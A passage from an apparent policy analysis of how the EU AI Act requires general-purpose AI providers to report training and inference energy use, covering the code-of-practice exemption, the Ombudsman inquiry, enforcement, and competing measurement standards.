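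A provider that metered its cluster presumably has to report the reading, because it knows the consumption. But Annex XI doesn't require meters or specify which equipment counts. For the invented run of 16,000 accelerators, multiplying accelerator-hours by rated power gives 16,128 megawatt-hours. The sample method in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which converts operations directly to energy, gives about 8,800 for the run's 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Meters covering the whole site would show 30,636. A provider could defend any of these figures under the present text, although the largest is three and a half times the smallest.

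The AI Office can ask for the operation count, the training time and the energy figure together, and check whether they are consistent. This check doesn't work if the provider calculated the energy from the operation count, because the figures will then always be consistent, however much energy the cluster used.

It is also unclear which stages of training to include. Ebert and colleagues cite measurements for Bloomz-7B in which fine-tuning added 7,571 kilowatt-hours, or 15%, to the 51,686 used for the original training. The EU's guidelines on counting training operations include fine-tuning and synthetic data, but Annex XI doesn't say that the energy figure must cover the same work.

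The Commission could settle these questions without a new law. According to *Commission working on study to develop AI model energy efficiency framework* (2024), the Act lets it specify measurement methods in a delegated act, a binding supplement to existing legislation. The Commission was planning one in 2024 but has apparently not adopted it. In November 2024, the Commission official Irina Orssich said AI's impact on energy consumption had come up in the negotiations over the Act but was "hardly possible to measure" (Euronews, 2024). That may be true of AI's total effect on energy use, but it is too pessimistic about a single training run, since supercomputer sites had by then been metering long jobs under written rules for more than a decade.

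The Act exempts providers of open-source models from this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk, which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Olmo 3 32B, the model with the most detailed public energy account, very probably qualifies for the exemption. Even if its H100s had run at peak speed throughout, the 1.05 million GPU-hours of pre-training would have taken fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

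Only the authorities see the documentation, and they have to keep it confidential. That protects developers' secrets but gives outsiders nothing to compare. Companies that build products on a model receive different information, listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, which doesn't include energy. The Act therefore doesn't help customers choose whichever of two models uses less energy.

### Whether inference counts

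Annex XI refers to the resources used "to train the model" in one entry and to the energy consumption "of the model" in the next. The difference in wording could mean that the energy figure also covers inference, but both entries belong to a list about how the provider developed the model, which suggests that the figure covers only training.

Published summaries differ on how far the duty covers operations as well as training. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes it as covering both. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) describes the Act's coverage as primarily training. The foundation is an industry body that develops its own standard for software emissions, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps in the law. Even so, its reading fits the context of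 the entry better.

Ebert and colleagues find that inference dropped out of the Act's energy provisions during the negotiations, and they propose an interpretation that would bring it back. They argue that one response uses little energy compared with training, but a model produces a great many responses. Suppose a provider serves 100 million prompts a day with the mix of chat, reasoning and agents used earlier, at an average of 3.92 watt-hours each. The service would use 392 megawatt-hours a day, exceeding the total for the invented training run in 78 days and reaching nearly five times that total in a year.

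A provider can't know this total in advance, and may never know it if customers run the model on their own machines. The law firm White & Case notes in *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* that the duty falls only on providers, not on the businesses that use their models. A provider could still measure its own service, or report energy per token at a stated load, and update the documentation as usage changes. Ebert and colleagues are right about the goal, but the present wording only weakly supports requiring all of this, so it would be safer to write a clear rule than to rely on an ambitious interpretation.

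### The code of practice and its exemption

Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which industry, civil society and academia helped to write. Signatories to its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) commit to drawing up the documentation and keeping it up to date. The code includes a form with entries for the energy used in training and, where applicable, inference. According to the Green Software Foundation, a provider may leave out the energy figure if it lacks "critical information from compute or hardware provider".

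A developer that rents its machines may well lack meter readings, but it could probably still estimate the energy used, because its invoices show how many chips it rented and for how long. The exception might be a cloud company's own chip, if the company keeps the chip's power draw secret. Even then, the developer could ask for that number when it signs the contract, and could estimate an upper limit if the company refused.

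Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislature, objected to the exemption as soon as the code was final. *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 29 July 2025 that he wanted the Commission to fix the exemption during its forthcoming assessment of the code. Three days later, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate.

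Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 30 October that Lagodinsky argued the exemption violated the binding text of the Act and made its transparency duties unenforceable. He has a good argument, because Annex XI allows an estimate when data are missing and doesn't mention leaving the entry blank.

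The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate and couldn't amend individual parts. Even on that view, it could have withheld approval until the drafters changed the clause. He had also suggested that the Commission approve the code through an implementing act, which would give the code general validity across the EU.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026. According to her office's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to address the complaint about energy reporting and to clarify why it couldn't assess individual elements of the code. She also asked how it would decide whether to adopt an implementing act, and requested a first meeting by 20 March.

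The European Ombudswoman has since closed the inquiry. On 8 October 2026, she encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). An ombudsman can't strike out a clause or order the Commission to adopt a measurement method, so closing the inquiry did not in itself remove the exemption.

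### Enforcement since August 2026

For its first year, the AI Office had no power to enforce these duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Models released before August 2025, including xAI's Grok 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

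The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can use the same power to ask for a model's energy documentation. In June, the Council of the EU had approved amendments to streamline parts of the Act, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Enforcement for general-purpose models still began on schedule.

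The threat of a fine should persuade providers to have a figure ready, but it gives them much less reason to make sure the figure is accurate. If a provider reported 8,800 megawatt-hours for the invented run, the AI Office might doubt the number but would have no official method for showing it was wrong.

### The consultation and the proposed label

The Commission is slowly working on such a method. In 2024 it invited bids for a study on measuring AI's energy use and promoting more efficient, lower-emission systems. To inform the study, it ran a consultation from April to mid-May 2026. The Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission sought answers from AI developers and deployers, and from companies that supply them with components and services.

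Jones (2026), in *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight*, lists the data it asked about:

- computing: the number of operations and their numerical precision, power draw, energy use and load factors;
- electricity: consumption measured by software or by hardware;
- hardware: the models and configurations of the machines, their location and the data centre's overheads;
- other information: measurement methods, assumptions and energy supply.

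This list is better than Annex XI's because a reader could begin to compare workloads using precision and load factors, and could tell from the overheads whether a figure includes cooling. It has no separate entry for the averaging window, although a description of the measurement method might include it. The consultation also asked which of these items companies can obtain, which is the practical question behind the dispute over the code.

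The AI Office said it would publish an aggregated summary of the answers. It had apparently published neither the summary nor a final measurement framework by early December 2026.

The study is also meant to help design an energy and emissions label for AI. MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Commission lacks a legal basis for one under the AI Act. That seems right, because the power to specify how providers measure energy for confidential documentation doesn't obviously extend to requiring them to show customers a rating. The Commission could offer a voluntary label or propose new legislation, but a voluntary label might attract as few companies as MLPerf's training power tests have.

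A label would also need an efficiency rating instead of the energy consumption reported under Annex XI. A label based on total training energy would favour small models even if they were trained inefficiently. A fair label would need a standard workload and, if it covered inference, a minimum answer quality.

The Commission has proposed a colour-coded label for data centres, like the ones on household appliances. Jones describes efficiency classes based on PUE and on water usage effectiveness, the ratio of a site's water use to the energy used by its computing equipment. The label would give developers a published PUE for their estimates, but it could mislead buyers of computing, because a site that replaces server fans with efficient pumps uses less electricity but might get a worse class.

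### Standards under the AI Act

The Act also relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. Article 40, which the French regulator Arcep (2025) quotes, requires the Commission to ask for standards on reducing the energy used by high-risk AI systems over their life cycle. For general-purpose models, it mentions only "energy-efficient development", so inference could fall outside these standards as well.

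According to SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, the Commission sent its first request for AI standards in May 2023, many months before the Act was final. The Commission's first report on progress with the energy standards isn't due until August 2028. In that report, the Commission may recommend binding measures if the standards prove inadequate.

In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, called for more transparency in how these bodies reach their decisions. The people who draft an energy standard will choose which equipment to count, and each choice favours some companies' hardware over others'. Outsiders could judge those choices more easily if they could see who proposed them and why.

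### What the technical standards specify

Several bodies have written or begun standards of their own. The Green Software Foundation's Software Carbon Intensity for AI, or SCI for AI, extends an international standard for software emissions, ISO/IEC 21031. It calculates a score with this formula:

SCI = (*E* × *I* + *M*) ÷ *R*

- *E* is the energy used, including that of machines reserved for the work;
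- *I* is the carbon emitted per unit of electricity on the local grid;
- *M* is a share of the emissions from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware;
- *R* is the functional unit, such as a token or an operation.

Suppose the hypothetical run used electricity at the US grid average of 0.39 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. Its 30,636 megawatt-hours would cause about 11,950 tonnes of emissions. If manufacturing the servers emitted 10,000 tonnes and they last four years, 60 days of use adds about 411 tonnes. The total is about 0.62 milligrams of carbon dioxide equivalent for each of the 20 trillion training tokens.

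A developer may choose to report emissions per training token, per operation or per parameter, and the choice can greatly change how models compare. Training the same model on twice as many tokens would roughly double its emissions and its score per parameter, but would hardly change its score per token. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, dividing by all 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones lowers the score by a factor of 18. The foundation advises providers to distinguish total from active parameters, but this helps only if readers notice which count a score uses.

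A carbon score also hides differences in energy. By the foundation's figures, 1,000 megawatt-hours cause about 20 tonnes of emissions in Sweden and 700 in Poland. Hardware aside, a Swedish run could use 35 times as much electricity as a Polish one and get the same score. Carbon is the right measure for climate impact, but a grid planner or an auditor would need *E* by itself.

SCI for AI does help define training. Its boundary for providers includes synthetic data, model development and evaluation, so a figure for Olmo 3 would probably be closer to the project's 12,280 megawatt-hours than to the 1,727 for final pre-training. But companies calculate their own scores, and the foundation acknowledges that the standard doesn't require independent verification.

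The G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026) describes work by the other standards bodies. Two of the documents it describes are technical reports, which provide background for future standards but don't set requirements. ISO/IEC TR 20226 covers environmental aspects of AI systems and possible metrics. CEN/CLC/TR 18145, from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, covers techniques for reducing AI's impact and ways to measure it.

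The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the European body ETSI have a joint method for assessing AI's environmental impact over its full life cycle, and France's AFNOR has another. Both methods cover training and inference and count all flows of energy and raw materials, so they should include cooling. But the results are given by category of environmental impact, so a reader might not be able to find the electricity used for cooling, or even total electricity use.

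P7100, a standard still in development at the engineering association IEEE, comes closest to an energy account. It covers electricity (in kilowatt-hours), water and several other impacts, and includes methods for separating AI from other work on shared machines. That would help with clusters that run both training and inference. It also uses operations per kilowatt-hour as an indicator of efficiency, which can make low-precision arithmetic look more efficient even when the model learns less from each operation.

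The table compares these documents with MLPerf's training tests. Except for SCI for AI and MLPerf, the entries are based on the G7's short descriptions, so the full standards may contain more detailed rules.

| Document | Fixed workload | Averaging window | Cooling boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCI for AI | no, only a choice of functional units | none specified, but reserved time counts | not specified |
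| ISO/IEC TR 20226 | none described | none described | none described |
| CEN/CLC/TR 18145 | none described | none described | none described |
| ITU-T L.1801 and ETSI ES 204 135 | none described | full life cycle, no metering period described | all energy flows, so presumably included |
| AFNOR Spec 2314 | none described | full life cycle, no metering period described | all energy flows, so presumably included |
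| IEEE P7100 | none described | full life cycle, no metering period described | none described |
| MLPerf Training | model, data and quality target | between start and stop marks | server fans included, building cooling excluded |

A standard for energy accounts does not need to specify a workload, because developers have to report on the models they actually train. The lack of a defined measurement window is a more serious problem. "Full life cycle" covers both training and use, but it does not specify whether developers must keep measuring during a three-day repair, or how long a gap in the readings can be.

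The G7's overview lists 13 initiatives, including Google's Gemini study and the AI Energy Score leaderboard, but not MLPerf, SPEC or the Green500. The omission is strange because those three have the most detailed rules for metering a computer while it works. The Commission could use their rules on timing, sampling and meter accuracy in a delegated act, instead of waiting for the environmental standards to include such rules.
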